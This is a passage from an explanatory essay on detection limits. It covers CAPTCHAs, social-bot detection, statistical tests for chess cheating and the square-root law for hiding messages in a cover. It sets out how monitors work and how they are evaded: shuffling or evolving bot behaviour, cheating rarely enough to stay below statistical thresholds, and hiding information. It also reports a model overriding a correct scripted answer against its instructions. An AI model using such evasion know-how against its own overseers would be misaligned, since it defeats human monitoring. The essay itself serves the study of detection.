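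| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest sliding puzzle | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

Searles and colleagues concluded that bots can outperform people on all of these tests. The comparison is rougher than it looks in the table, because the software results came from separate studies under different conditions. For distorted text, the human figure measures how often participants agreed with one another. Average agreement rose from 65% to 85% when the researchers ignored capitalization.

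The human figure for the checkbox matches the share of participants who got only the checkbox. Google gave the rest image challenges, which was 15% of participants on its easiest setting and 29% on its strictest. If those participants were all human, as Searles and colleagues had good reason to think, these percentages are in effect false alarm rates.

Even allowing for these problems, the gap between people and software that von Ahn and colleagues relied on has disappeared, and repeating the test can't restore it. If people pass an image test 81% of the time and software 85%, requiring three passes in a row would let through 53% of people and 61% of attempts by software.

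Plesner and colleagues compared their CAPTCHA-solving program, which passed every time, with a person. The program needed 2.7 challenges on average and the person needed 3.5, a difference that could have been due to chance. Because they tested only one person, who mostly got a different type of challenge than the program did, the result is better evidence about the program than about people in general.

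### What real users pay

These tests burden people mainly by taking up their time. Solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 60-year-old would need about 3.6 seconds more than a 20-year-old. In a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started a paid series of CAPTCHAs gave up before the end. Those who encountered the CAPTCHAs while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had signed up to solve them. A real website would lose some of these people as customers.

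CAPTCHAs can burden disabled people much more than other users. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that color-blind people would fail a test that required them to distinguish colors. Blind users can't solve a visual puzzle, so many sites offer an audio one. An earlier study cited by Searles and colleagues found that audio puzzles took 28.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 seconds for distorted text. Software became good at audio puzzles too, and Plesner and colleagues report that reCAPTCHA therefore limits how many a user can solve, which restricts the blind users who depend on them.

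Watching behavior removes the puzzle but can create new obstacles. A blind person who navigates by keyboard produces no mouse movements to score, and a person with a tremor may not match anything in a baseline built from 58 people. Someone who deletes cookies for privacy loses the history that made Google's checkbox easy to pass. Plesner and colleagues warn that v3 could lock such people out of important services. For this reason, many sites fall back on the older image test when the score is low.

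### CAPTCHAs in 2026

By 2026 software could pass many visual tests cheaply. *Robot Visions* (2026) reports breaking reCAPTCHA at no cost and without training a model for the task. In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes the original premise as economic, because the task was easy for people and hard for programs, and writes that software now passes faster than people. Many tests are now easier for software than for people.

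Some puzzles still cause trouble for very capable general-purpose models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a security report that included a transcript of one of its Claude models attempting a CAPTCHA, which required finding the shape that didn't match the others. According to a news account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model went over the same images again and again, doubting its conclusions, until the challenge expired. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model overruled a correct answer from a simple script and lost 20 points, while weaker models followed their instructions and kept the script's answer.

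These failures show that general ability doesn't guarantee success on every puzzle, but they offer a website little lasting protection. An attacker can use a specialized program or pay a person to solve the puzzles that a general model fails. The remaining case for CAPTCHAs is that they are cheap to run. *reCAPTCHA v2 vs v3 vs Enterprise* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google charged nothing for the first 10,000 assessments a month and a flat $8 for up to 100,000. At that price, a site can justify a test that stops only the least profitable attacks, if it has other ways to catch the rest and the test doesn't turn away too many people.

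## Social bots on Twitter and the turn to group detection

An operator who gets thousands of accounts past a CAPTCHA still has to use them, which gives the social network another chance to detect them. A social bot is a social media account that software partly or fully controls. Some are harmless, such as the Twitter account that imitates Big Ben by tweeting every hour. Others pose as people to sell products, spread rumors or make a politician look popular. Researchers first tried to detect these bots by examining one account at a time. When operators made each account look ordinary, researchers began comparing accounts with one another.

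### From crude spam to plausible people

In *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, Cresci (2020) describes three waves of bots. First-wave bots, up to about 2011, had few followers, posted little and were obviously automated. Second-wave bots had more followers and no longer sent the same message over and over. Third-wave bots had detailed profiles and mixed their spam with harmless posts. Cresci dates this wave from 2016, though some of the accounts he had studied were already active in 2014.

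Most early detectors were classifiers trained on accounts already labeled as bots or people. To collect examples, one team set up accounts that posted meaningless messages, expecting that only bots would follow them, and identified thousands of bots that way. The best-known detector, Botometer, came out of Indiana University in 2014 under the name BotOrNot. As Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) explain in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, it computes more than 1,000 features of an account, covering its profile, friends, network and timing, and the content and sentiment of its posts. It then gives the account a score, with a higher score meaning that the account is more likely to be a bot.

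This approach assumes that a bot differs from a person in ways that show in a single account. A team led by Chao Yang built a classifier specifically for the second wave. It worked well at first but failed on the third wave.

### Old and new bots compared

A losing candidate for mayor of Rome in 2014 hired a marketing firm that used almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts. Each had a stolen photo, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them real people. On an ordinary day the accounts posted a few quotations, songs and videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. Dozens of people tried to talk to the bots and never got an answer.

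*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) used these accounts and two similar groups to test whether anyone could still recognize a bot. One of the other groups promoted Talnts, an app for hiring artists, and the other advertised products on Amazon. For comparison, the researchers included several sets of older spam bots, 3,351 fake followers bought from three online sellers, and the accounts of 3,474 people who had answered a simple question on Twitter.

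They let most of these accounts run for years, then checked which ones Twitter had suspended.

| Accounts | Number | Still active | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3,474 | 97% | under 1% |
| New bots: Rome election | 991 | 95% | 5% |
| New bots: Talnts app | 3,457 | 96% | 4% |
| New bots: Amazon products | 464 | nearly 100% | none |
| Old bots: second-wave spam | 1,000 | 89% | 9% |
| Old bots: scam links | 100 | 1% | 99% |
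| Fake followers | 3,351 | 25% | 73% |

The new bots survived on Twitter at about the same rate as real people's accounts. This doesn't prove that Twitter failed to detect them, since it may have noticed some and left them alone. But most of the second-wave bots also survived, years after researchers had published a way to find them.

Next, the researchers paid 247 people from 42 countries to judge more than 4,000 accounts. At least three people looked at each account, and the majority decided. They recognized 91% of the old bots and 92% of the real people, but only 24% of the new bots. The 91% overstates how well people recognize old bots, because the researchers kept only participants who had passed a test that included old bots.

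Finally, the researchers ran published detectors on the Rome and Amazon bots, mixed with real people's accounts. The table also shows the paid workers' results on the same two groups of bots. The false alarm rates are for the Rome test.

| Who or what judged the accounts | Rome bots caught | False alarm rate | Amazon bots caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | 8% | 8% | 51% |
| BotOrNot | 21% | 8% | 95% |
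| Chao Yang's classifier | 17% | 14% | 41% |
| Clustering on 126 features, mostly about text | 36% | 30% | 31% |
| Clustering on links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 94% | 6% | 93% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 86% |

The workers flagged the Rome bots no more often than they flagged real people. BotOrNot did little better on those bots, but it caught more of the Amazon bots than the researchers' own method, digital DNA, did, so judging accounts one at a time did not fail in every case.

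The last three methods in the table compare accounts with one another. The first of these three did badly because the new bots' text looked like everyone else's. Comparing accounts helps only when the monitor measures something the operator's accounts have in common.

The test also favored methods that look for similarity between accounts, because the researchers had identified the bots by comparing timelines for similar behavior. They would probably have failed to identify a bot that behaved unlike any other, so missing it would not have counted against a method.

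### Digital DNA

Cresci's group introduced its method in *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016) and described it more fully in *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017). The method turns each account's history into a string of letters, one per action. In the basic version, A stands for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. The method ignores the tweets' content and posting times, and looks for long stretches of letters that several accounts share.

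Here are five made-up accounts with ten actions each:

1. ATATTAATCA
2. CATATTAATT
3. TTATTAATAC
4. ACCAAACTAC
5. CAACATCCCA

Account 1 tweets, retweets and occasionally replies, and nothing about it is suspicious by itself. But it shares the eight-letter run ATATTAAT with account 2, and accounts 1, 2 and 3 all contain the seven-letter run TATTAAT. No run longer than two letters appears in four of the accounts, and the longest run that all five share is AA.

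| Number of accounts that must share the run | Longest shared run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 |

The length can only stay the same or fall as more accounts have to share the run. It falls quickly among real people, but in a group of bots it stays high until the number of accounts nears the size of the group, then drops sharply. In the example, the sharp drop is between three accounts and four, so the program labels accounts 1, 2 and 3 as bots. The match could be chance with strings this short, but real strings can be up to 3,200 letters long.

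One version of the method uses labeled accounts to learn where to make the cut. The other cuts at the steepest drop, so it needs no examples of bots and no baseline of normal behavior learned in advance. This second version produced the results in the table above, catching 963 of the 991 Rome bots and wrongly flagging 18 of 942 people.

Half the accounts in that test were bots, a far higher share than on Twitter as a whole. If only 50 of 5,000 accounts were bots and the method had the same error rates, it would flag about 49 bots and 95 people. Cresci and colleagues also tested mixtures with between 1% and 10% bots, and the method performed better as the share of bots rose. They intended it mainly for narrower groups, such as everyone who retweets a particular candidate. In Rome, about half of those accounts were bots. Applying the method to a well-chosen group can therefore raise the base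 rate.

### What it costs to make a thousand accounts differ

A single retweet does little for a politician, but a thousand within a few minutes can make him look popular. The operator therefore needs the accounts to do the same thing at about the same time. A Rome bot viewed alone looks like a person who likes quotations and supports a local candidate, but comparing a thousand of them shows that they all retweet the candidate whenever he posts.

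The operator can try to break up the pattern by shuffling the order of each account's actions. This takes almost no effort, so Cresci and colleagues tested it by randomly reordering the Rome and Amazon bots' strings 1,000 times. The shared runs became shorter but remained much longer than those of real people, because each group of bots relied heavily on one kind of action, and a string of mostly retweets still contains long runs of retweets after shuffling.

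Operators who want to go further have to change what the accounts do. The accounts could write more original posts or hold conversations, but somebody has to produce that material. They could also take turns supporting the candidate, but then he gets fewer retweets from the same number of accounts. Wagner and Soto's disguised attack on a program monitor had a similar drawback, since most of its system calls did none of the intruder's work. Group detection is hardest on operators who need many accounts acting together, and it does not help against a single bot working alone.

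People hired to post spam would vary more than software does, so Cresci and colleagues suggested a looser measure for them that allows gaps. The strings ATTA and ACTTA share an unbroken run of only three letters, TTA, but all four letters of ATTA appear in the same order in both. A looser measure would probably find more chance resemblances between innocent people.

Coordination can also be innocent, as when fans of a band or members of a protest movement all repost the same message within minutes. Cresci wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet proposed a computational way to tell authentic from inauthentic coordination. Group detection therefore has the same problem as intrusion detection, where abnormal behavior was not necessarily harmful.

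Comparing accounts also takes more computing than scoring them separately. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, and some group methods may have to compare every pair. Digital DNA avoids this by using an algorithm from the study of real DNA. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of accounts.

Despite these difficulties, researchers moved toward group detection. In Cresci's review of 236 detectors, new group methods outnumbered new single-account methods for the first time in 2018. Facebook and Twitter publicly acknowledged the importance of coordinated behavior at about the same time.

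### Breeding the next generation of bots

Researchers had usually built new detectors only after finding bots that existing detectors missed, which gave bot operators a long head start. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) tried to anticipate the next bots by generating them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the changes that improve their scores.

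The candidates were groups of simulated accounts, each just a string of 2,000 letters, one per action. Every string started as 1,000 tweets followed by 500 replies and 500 retweets. In each round, the program changed a few letters at random, swapped stretches between accounts and moved accounts between groups. It kept changes that brought a group's curve of shared runs closer to the curve for real people. After 20,000 rounds, the simulated accounts were about as similar to one another as real people are, with a difference of only 3% on the researchers' overall measure.

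These bots have to mimic people as a group, which means their accounts can resemble one another only as much as strangers' accounts do. Digital DNA had caught 86% of the real Amazon bots with no false alarms. It caught 21% of the simulated bots and flagged 20% of the people, so its alarms barely distinguished bots from people.

The simulated bots, however, were too random, whereas the Rome and Amazon bots had been too repetitive. People have habits, such as tweeting far more often than they reply. The researchers measured how evenly each account spread its actions over the three kinds, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Real people averaged 0.8 and the simulated bots almost 1. Cresci and colleagues proposed adding this measure to future detectors, which would force bot operators to imitate one more feature of human behavior.

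The simulation makes evasion look easier than it would be for someone operating real bots. The algorithm rewarded accounts only for resembling people, so they didn't have to promote anyone, whereas real bots must keep serving a customer while they disguise themselves. Yang, Varol and colleagues also warned that publishing such work might inspire people who make bots.

### False alarms and misleading benchmarks

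While some researchers worked on group detection, many social scientists relied on Botometer to count the bots in political debates. They typically chose a threshold and treated every account that scored above it as a bot. Studies in leading journals used this method even though Botometer's developers advised against it.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the practice on accounts that should have been easy to classify. Their human accounts included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of their bots openly described themselves as bots. They also used Botometer's own training data. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019.

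They then assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots, the top of a range that Botometer's makers had estimated. At a threshold of 0.76 out of 1, which an earlier study had used, 41% of the accounts that Botometer flagged were human. It also missed about 80% of the bots. In a population of 100,000 accounts, that works out to:

- 15,000 bots, of which Botometer flags about 3,000
- 85,000 people, of whom it flags about 2,100

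The implied false alarm rate is only about 2.5%, so this is Axelsson's base-rate problem again, even though bots are far more common on Twitter than intrusions are on a network. In a mix of German politicians' accounts and mostly English-language bots, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A researcher could get a different count of bots by choosing a different week.

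Botometer's makers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their posting. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians Botometer had flagged and found only one who had, a member of parliament whose Facebook posts automatically appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted. A newer version of Botometer performed better overall. The test may also have been harder than it looked, because a tool trained largely on spam and deception can miss a bot that openly posts art. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser still considered Botometer useful as a first step, with a person checking the results.

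Botometer and its rivals had earned their reputations on benchmarks, which are shared sets of accounts already labeled as bots or people. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) showed that a high score on these benchmarks could mean little. They replaced elaborate detectors with at most four yes/no questions per account. On seven of the ten benchmarks where they could compare accuracy, this simple method came within five percentage points of the best published detector.

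On a popular benchmark that Cresci's group had released in 2017, checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake" was enough to tell bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account asked people who tweeted about an earthquake for more information. The benchmark included the people who answered, and the researchers used the same 3,474 people to test digital DNA.

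Other benchmarks had similar quirks. In one, checking whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, probably because the benchmark's makers had started from well-known users and automatically labeled verified accounts as human. In another, an account's creation date helped identify bots, because the researchers had collected their spam bots over a few months and few of the bots were more than a month old when collection began.

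A detector that has learned the general features of bots should also work on a benchmark it wasn't trained on. Hays and colleagues tested a detector on each of ten benchmarks after training it on the other nine. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on bots and on people. Guessing would score 50%, and the detector scored between 52% and 57% on six of the ten. It did better on the other four, but the highest scores came where benchmarks shared accounts or collection methods. More data of the same kind would therefore probably not solve the problem.

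This criticism weakens the case for digital DNA without refuting it. The method doesn't use the text of tweets, so it can't have relied on the word "earthquake". But people who answer questions from a stranger may reply more often than most users, and replies are one of the three actions the method records. Hays and colleagues didn't test whether the long runs shared by bots would still stand out against a more typical group of people.

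By 2023 leading researchers were criticizing their own field. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), including Filippo Menczer, one of Botometer's developers, wrote that "widespread biases, hyped results, and misconceptions" plagued work on social bots.

### Bots that write with a language model

Early operators had to copy text or write it themselves, and repeated text helped make their accounts easier to detect. A language model can easily write something different for every account. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early example, a botnet (a network of bots under common control) called fox8. It had 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT.

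According to the Tech Policy Press article *Researchers identify false Twitter personas likely powered by ChatGPT*, Yang and Menczer found the bots by searching six months of tweets for the phrase "as an ai language model", not by using a detector. ChatGPT often used such words when it declined a request, and the bots had posted some of its refusals by mistake. The phrase is a trace of automation, like a click without any pointer movement. They then checked the accounts by hand.

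An operator can easily remove that trace by filtering out the phrase, so the search was bound to find careless operators. It does not show how many others were using language models at the time.

The accounts posed as different people but behaved alike. They posted machine-written text and stolen images, promoted suspicious websites, and replied to and retweeted one another. In the 2024 version of the study, Yang and Menczer report that these patterns of coordination were enough to detect the accounts, but programs designed to recognize machine-written text couldn't distinguish them from human accounts.

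That result fits the reasoning behind group detection. ChatGPT gave the accounts varied text, but the operator still used them to push the same sites and boost one another. But this is only one botnet, and it was not carefully hidden. A language model could also make accounts differ in other ways, by giving each its own interests and conversations, which an operator would otherwise have to pay someone to invent.

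Operators have also made the accounts' technical traces harder to spot. *Kai-Cheng Yang: The Social Bots are Coming*, a report of a talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes botnets that post through hundreds of real phones connected to one computer, and newer ones that use virtual phones in the cloud. Yang expected that combining these botnets with language models would make bots extremely difficult to detect from what they write. The operator would still need the accounts to work toward a common aim, and the more accounts that act together, the more evidence a group detector has to work with.

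## Computer help in online chess and the limits of any statistical test

A group detector gets more evidence with every account that a bot operator adds. But someone cheating at chess may need help with only one or two moves, and an honest player could have found either of them. Chess is otherwise very well suited to monitoring, because there is a complete record of every decision, a rating for every regular player, and chess programs, called engines, that judge moves better than any person.

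Chess ratings use the Elo system, which is based on game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. Grandmasters are typically rated at least 2500, and the world's best are around 2800.

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much a little help improves a player's score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Keren had an engine play against itself at a rating of 1500, about the level of a player who has moved beyond beginner, while a much stronger engine occasionally chose a move for White.

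| Help for White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One move at a well-chosen moment | 0.705 |
| Two moves at well-chosen moments | 0.822 |

People are worse than engines at turning an advantage into a win, so Keren estimated that one well-timed move would give a human player of that strength a score of about 0.63, which is still a gain of roughly 85 rating points.

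### Predicting an honest player's moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who advises FIDE, the International Chess Federation, developed the best-known statistical test for chess cheating. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) describes the model behind the test, which predicts how often a player of a given rating will choose each available move.

An engine first evaluates the moves in units of a pawn. The model then gives each move a share that shrinks as the move gets worse:

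share = e^(−(gap ÷ s)^c)

The gap is the difference between the move's evaluation and the best move's. The other two numbers, s and c, describe the player's skill. A player with a low s ("sensitivity") notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high c ("competence") is better at avoiding clearly bad ones. A move's probability is its share divided by the total of all shares.

Suppose a position has only three sensible moves. For players rated 2600, Regan and Haworth's fitted values are s = 0.089 and c = 0.506, which give the moves shares of 1, 0.35 and 0.09. The best move's probability is therefore 1 ÷ 1.44, or about 70%.

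| Move | Chosen by a player rated 2600 | Chosen by a player rated 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| The best move | 70% | 61% |
| A move 0.1 pawns worse | 24% | 27% |
| A move 0.5 pawns worse | 6% | 12% |

If the only alternative to the best move were two pawns worse, the stronger player would find the best move 99% of the time and the weaker one 95% of the time, so matching the engine in that position is hardly evidence of computer help.

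Regan and Haworth fitted the model to tournament games between players of nearly equal rating. They left out the first eight moves, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 2600 matched the engine's first choice on 54.2% of moves, compared with a predicted 55.0%. Players rated 1600 matched it on 42.9%, only about 11 percentage points less than players rated a thousand points higher. The average error separated the two groups better, at 0.064 pawns per move for the stronger players and 0.137 for the weaker ones.

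To test a player, Regan adds up the predicted probabilities of a match across all the player's positions to get the expected number of matches. The z-score is the actual number minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of chance variation. A position with a predicted match probability of r adds r × (1 − r) to the square of the standard deviation. Regan calculates a similar score for average error.

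The calculation treats moves as independent. Regan and Haworth admit that this is wrong when several moves carry out one plan. If good moves come in clusters, honest players' totals will vary more than the formula predicts. Regan's slides for the talk *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* describe millions of randomized trials to check that the scores follow the expected bell curve. The model also depends on an accurate rating. A teenager who has improved faster than her rating will score too high without any help.

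### Three engine moves in a game

Suppose an honest player matches the engine's first choice on 55% of moves, whatever the position. In a 40-move game she can expect 22 matches, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 3.15.

Now she takes three moves from the engine. She would have matched it on 55% of those moves anyway, so the help adds 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 matches on average. That raises her count by 0.43 standard deviations, too little to notice in one game.

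If she does this in 100 games, the extra matches grow to 135. The standard deviation grows only to 31.5, because good and bad luck partly cancel, so the shift is 4.3 standard deviations. With one engine move per game, she would need 900 games to produce the same shift.

A cheat who needs help only once never supplies the hundred games. Adding 99 honest games to the one with the engine move makes detection harder, because a single engine move in 4,000 shifts the total by only 0.014 standard deviations.

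### How rare is rare enough

An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 31,574 tests. Chess.com had about 20 million monthly players in 2022, so if it tested each of them once, about 630 honest players would score above 4. Another set of Regan's slides, *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, therefore recommends requiring a score above 5, or perhaps 4.5 or 4.75, when there is no other evidence. An arbiter can still use lower scores to decide whom to watch or to support an observation that someone has already made.

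Chess.com estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat. At 0.14%, the 20 million would include 28,000 cheaters. A test that caught only a tenth of them would be right in about four of every five alarms, but it would still accuse the 630 honest players. The base rate is also uncertain. Keren reports that the site now closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. At that pace, it would close 0.14% of its 200 million accounts in less than three months.

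Overlooking how many chances an unusual result has had to occur can do serious harm. In 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, publicly questioned a run in which Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, scored 45.5 points in 46 online games. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, call this an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, treating an improbable result as proof of guilt. Chess.com had run nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

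According to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), the economist and grandmaster David Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to 50 top online players and found that their streaks were normal. Other experts rejected his use of accuracy scores and performance ratings as proof. Kramnik replied that his findings were preliminary and that publishing statistics was not an accusation. David Navara, one of the grandmasters Kramnik had named, described panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. In July 2026 FIDE banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, for how he made his allegations in public.

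### The case of Hans Niemann

In September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, in person at a tournament in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew the next day, and Chess.com closed Niemann's account. Niemann said he had cheated online at 12 and 16, but never in person or while streaming, and never for prize money after the age of 12.

Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report* (2022) concluded that Niemann had likely cheated in more than 100 online games between 2015 and 2020, including games in prize events and 25 games that he streamed. It found no concrete evidence that he had cheated in person.

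The site starts with its Strength Score, which measures how closely a player's moves match an engine's recommendations on a scale from 0 to 150. An engine playing alone typically scores at least 125, while people reach about 100 at most over several games. Niemann scored 85.5 in the games that led to his 2020 ban. The report lists 24 other grandmasters who confessed to cheating, with scores from 70 to 103. Many of these scores are well within human range, so the site could not have identified those players from their scores alone.

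Chess.com therefore used other evidence:

- Its analysts, some of them grandmasters, reviewed the games move by move and asked whether a person would have found each one.
- They compared the time a player spent on a move with its difficulty.
- The site recorded when a player switched to another window. In a letter to Niemann, its chief chess officer, Danny Rensch, wrote that Niemann played much better when he switched screens during his moves.
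- Rensch also said that Niemann had confessed in a 2020 phone call, and the report reproduced later messages between them about his ban.

Window switching is especially useful because it lets a monitor compare a player with himself. A talented player should play equally well whether or not he switches windows. But Rensch's letter gave no figures for this comparison, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

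The confessions are weaker evidence than they look. Chess.com told accused titled players that it might quietly give them a new account if they admitted something within 72 hours, which gave innocent players a reason to confess too. The list also leaves out honest players and those who never confessed, so it can't show how often the site is wrong.

Regan agreed with Chess.com that Niemann had cheated online, but disagreed about how much. TarjeiJS reports in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan's analysis for FIDE found cheating in 32 to 55 games. The difference may partly reflect evidence that only Chess.com had. Regan found no statistical evidence of cheating in the St. Louis tournament or in 13 others that Niemann had played in person.

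Carlsen objected that Regan's method could not detect one engine move per game. By Regan's rough estimate, the method needs a player to cheat on three moves per game over six to nine games before it has a fair chance of catching them. In the example above, cheating at that rate over nine games shifts the count by only 1.3 standard deviations. Regan's method can do better because cheats tend to seek help in hard positions, where each engine move adds more to the expected number of matches. It also gives little weight to obvious moves and measures the size of errors. But it would almost certainly miss a single decisive engine move.

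A clean result from such a test is therefore only weak evidence that a player didn't cheat. If someone thinks there is a 15% chance that a player cheated, and the test would catch one such cheat in five, a clean result should lower that estimate only to about 12%.

Smerdon, quoted by Doggers in *Chess.com*, thought that Chess.com's report would push people's estimates of the chance that Niemann had cheated in person toward 50%, whether they started above or below it. That can happen only if people disagree about how likely the same evidence would be if he had cheated. Otherwise, the report should move everyone's estimate in the same direction.

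No court decided whether Niemann had cheated. He sued Chess.com, Carlsen and others, and in June 2023 a federal judge dismissed his antitrust claims. The judge declined to consider his state-law claims, including defamation, according to Latham & Watkins' *Cross-Discipline Latham Team Calls Checkmate on High-Profile Chess Cheating Dispute* (2023), an account by Chess.com's lawyers. The parties settled that August. Chess.com stood by its report and restored Niemann's account, according to ChessBase's *Chess.com and Hans Niemann reach agreement*. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* found Carlsen's suspicions reasonable but did not find Niemann guilty of cheating in person. FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason.

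### Engines that play like people

Engine choices describe human play indirectly. Maia, an engine introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), instead predicts the move a person would make, including mistakes. Its developers trained nine versions, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million human games each. Unlike most strong engines, Maia doesn't search through possible continuations before moving, because searching made its predictions worse. Each version predicts best for players near the rating it was trained on, and steadily worse for players further away.

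A monitor could use Maia as its baseline and measure how unlikely each move is for a person with the player's rating, as well as whether the player agrees with the strongest engine. Keren also points to models of individual players, which would let a monitor compare a player's moves with those in his earlier games.

But Maia can also generate the behavior that such a monitor treats as normal. A player who copied its moves would make typical human mistakes, so a low rate of agreement with Stockfish, a leading engine, would no longer show that a person had chosen the moves. *Maia-2* (2024) uses a single model for all skill levels, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, an engine that models how long people think and when they resign, as well as which moves they choose.

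Imitating human play limits how much a cheat can gain, however. A player rated 1500 gains nothing from an engine that plays like someone rated 1500. If he uses the 1900 version of Maia, his moves look human but too strong for his rating, at least until it catches up. Maia is no help to a grandmaster. A program that always chose the most likely human move would also be too predictable, because people often choose the second or third most likely.

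### A ceiling for every test

Chess.com and Regan can improve their tests, but the overlap between the observed behavior of cheats and that of honest players limits how accurate any test can be.

Let P(x) be the probability of observing behavior x from an honest player, and Q(x) the probability of observing it from a cheater. The total variation distance between P and Q is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over every x that is more likely from a cheater. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

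For any test, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate is at most this distance. To prove it, let A be the set of behaviors that the test flags:

1. Detection rate − false alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A), which is the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over every x in A.
2. Dropping the negative terms and adding any missing positive ones can only increase this sum, and the result is the total variation distance.

A test that sometimes decides by tossing a coin is an average of tests like this, so the bound covers it too.

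Suppose that on a given move an honest player matches the engine 55% of the time and a cheat always does. The total variation distance between the two is 0.45. Flagging every player who matches catches all the cheats and 55% of the honest players, a difference of 45 percentage points. No test based only on whether that move matched can produce a larger difference.

The bound limits only the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates, so when cheating is rare, even a test that nearly reaches the bound can produce mostly false alarms.

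### How evidence adds up

Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for a long series of observations. A related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is easier. For each behavior x, take the logarithm of Q(x) ÷ P(x), then average the results over the behavior of cheats. This average, D, measures how strongly a typical observation of a cheat points to cheating. Pinsker's inequality connects the two quantities:

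total variation distance ≤ √(D ÷ 2)

The probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add. If one observation has divergence D, n of them together have divergence nD, and therefore:

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ √(nD ÷ 2)

Suppose the cheat in the chess example gets help at random moments, on average three times in 40 moves. Her match rate rises from 55% to about 58.4%, and D is about 0.0023 per move. The table compares Pinsker's limit with the best difference that any test of her matches could achieve.

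| Games | Shift in standard deviations | Best possible difference between the rates | Pinsker's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 17 points | 22 points |
| 10 | 1.4 | 50 points | 68 points |
| 100 | 4.3 | 97 points | none |

Pinsker's limit passes 100 percentage points after about 22 games and then no longer rules anything out. It can show that a monitor has too little evidence, but not that it has enough. The inequality implies that a difference of 90 points takes at least 18 games, but here it actually takes about 59.

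For small amounts of cheating, D is roughly proportional to the square of the share of moves that come from the engine. Dividing that share by three cuts the evidence per move to about a ninth, which is why one engine move per game took 900 games to produce the same shift that three engine moves per game produced in 100 games.

### Hidden messages and the square-root law

The same arithmetic applies to steganography, the practice of hiding a message by making small changes to something innocent, such as a photograph. The object that hides the message is called the cover.

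*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives an example of the square-root law. If a cover becomes four times as large, the sender can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection, so the message's share of the cover halves.

The law follows from how evidence accumulates. If the sender changes a small share of n elements, the total evidence is proportional to n times the square of that share. To keep the evidence constant as n grows, the share must shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The number of changed elements, which is n times the share, can therefore grow only as fast as √n.

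If the chess player uses three engine moves in one game, her count of matches with the engine shifts by 0.43 standard deviations. To keep the same shift over 100 games, she can use only 30 engine moves in total, rather than the 300 she would use at three per game. A monitor that measures the right thing will eventually detect someone who must keep cheating at a steady rate, but it may never detect someone who can cheat less and less often.

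The law depends on its assumptions. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes a version in which the hidden message can be longer by a factor of log n. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) warns against applying the law directly to real images, because plain covers hide changes much less well than highly textured ones. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to methods whose capacity grows in proportion to the size of the cover, and attributes the disagreement to different ideas of which methods are realistic.

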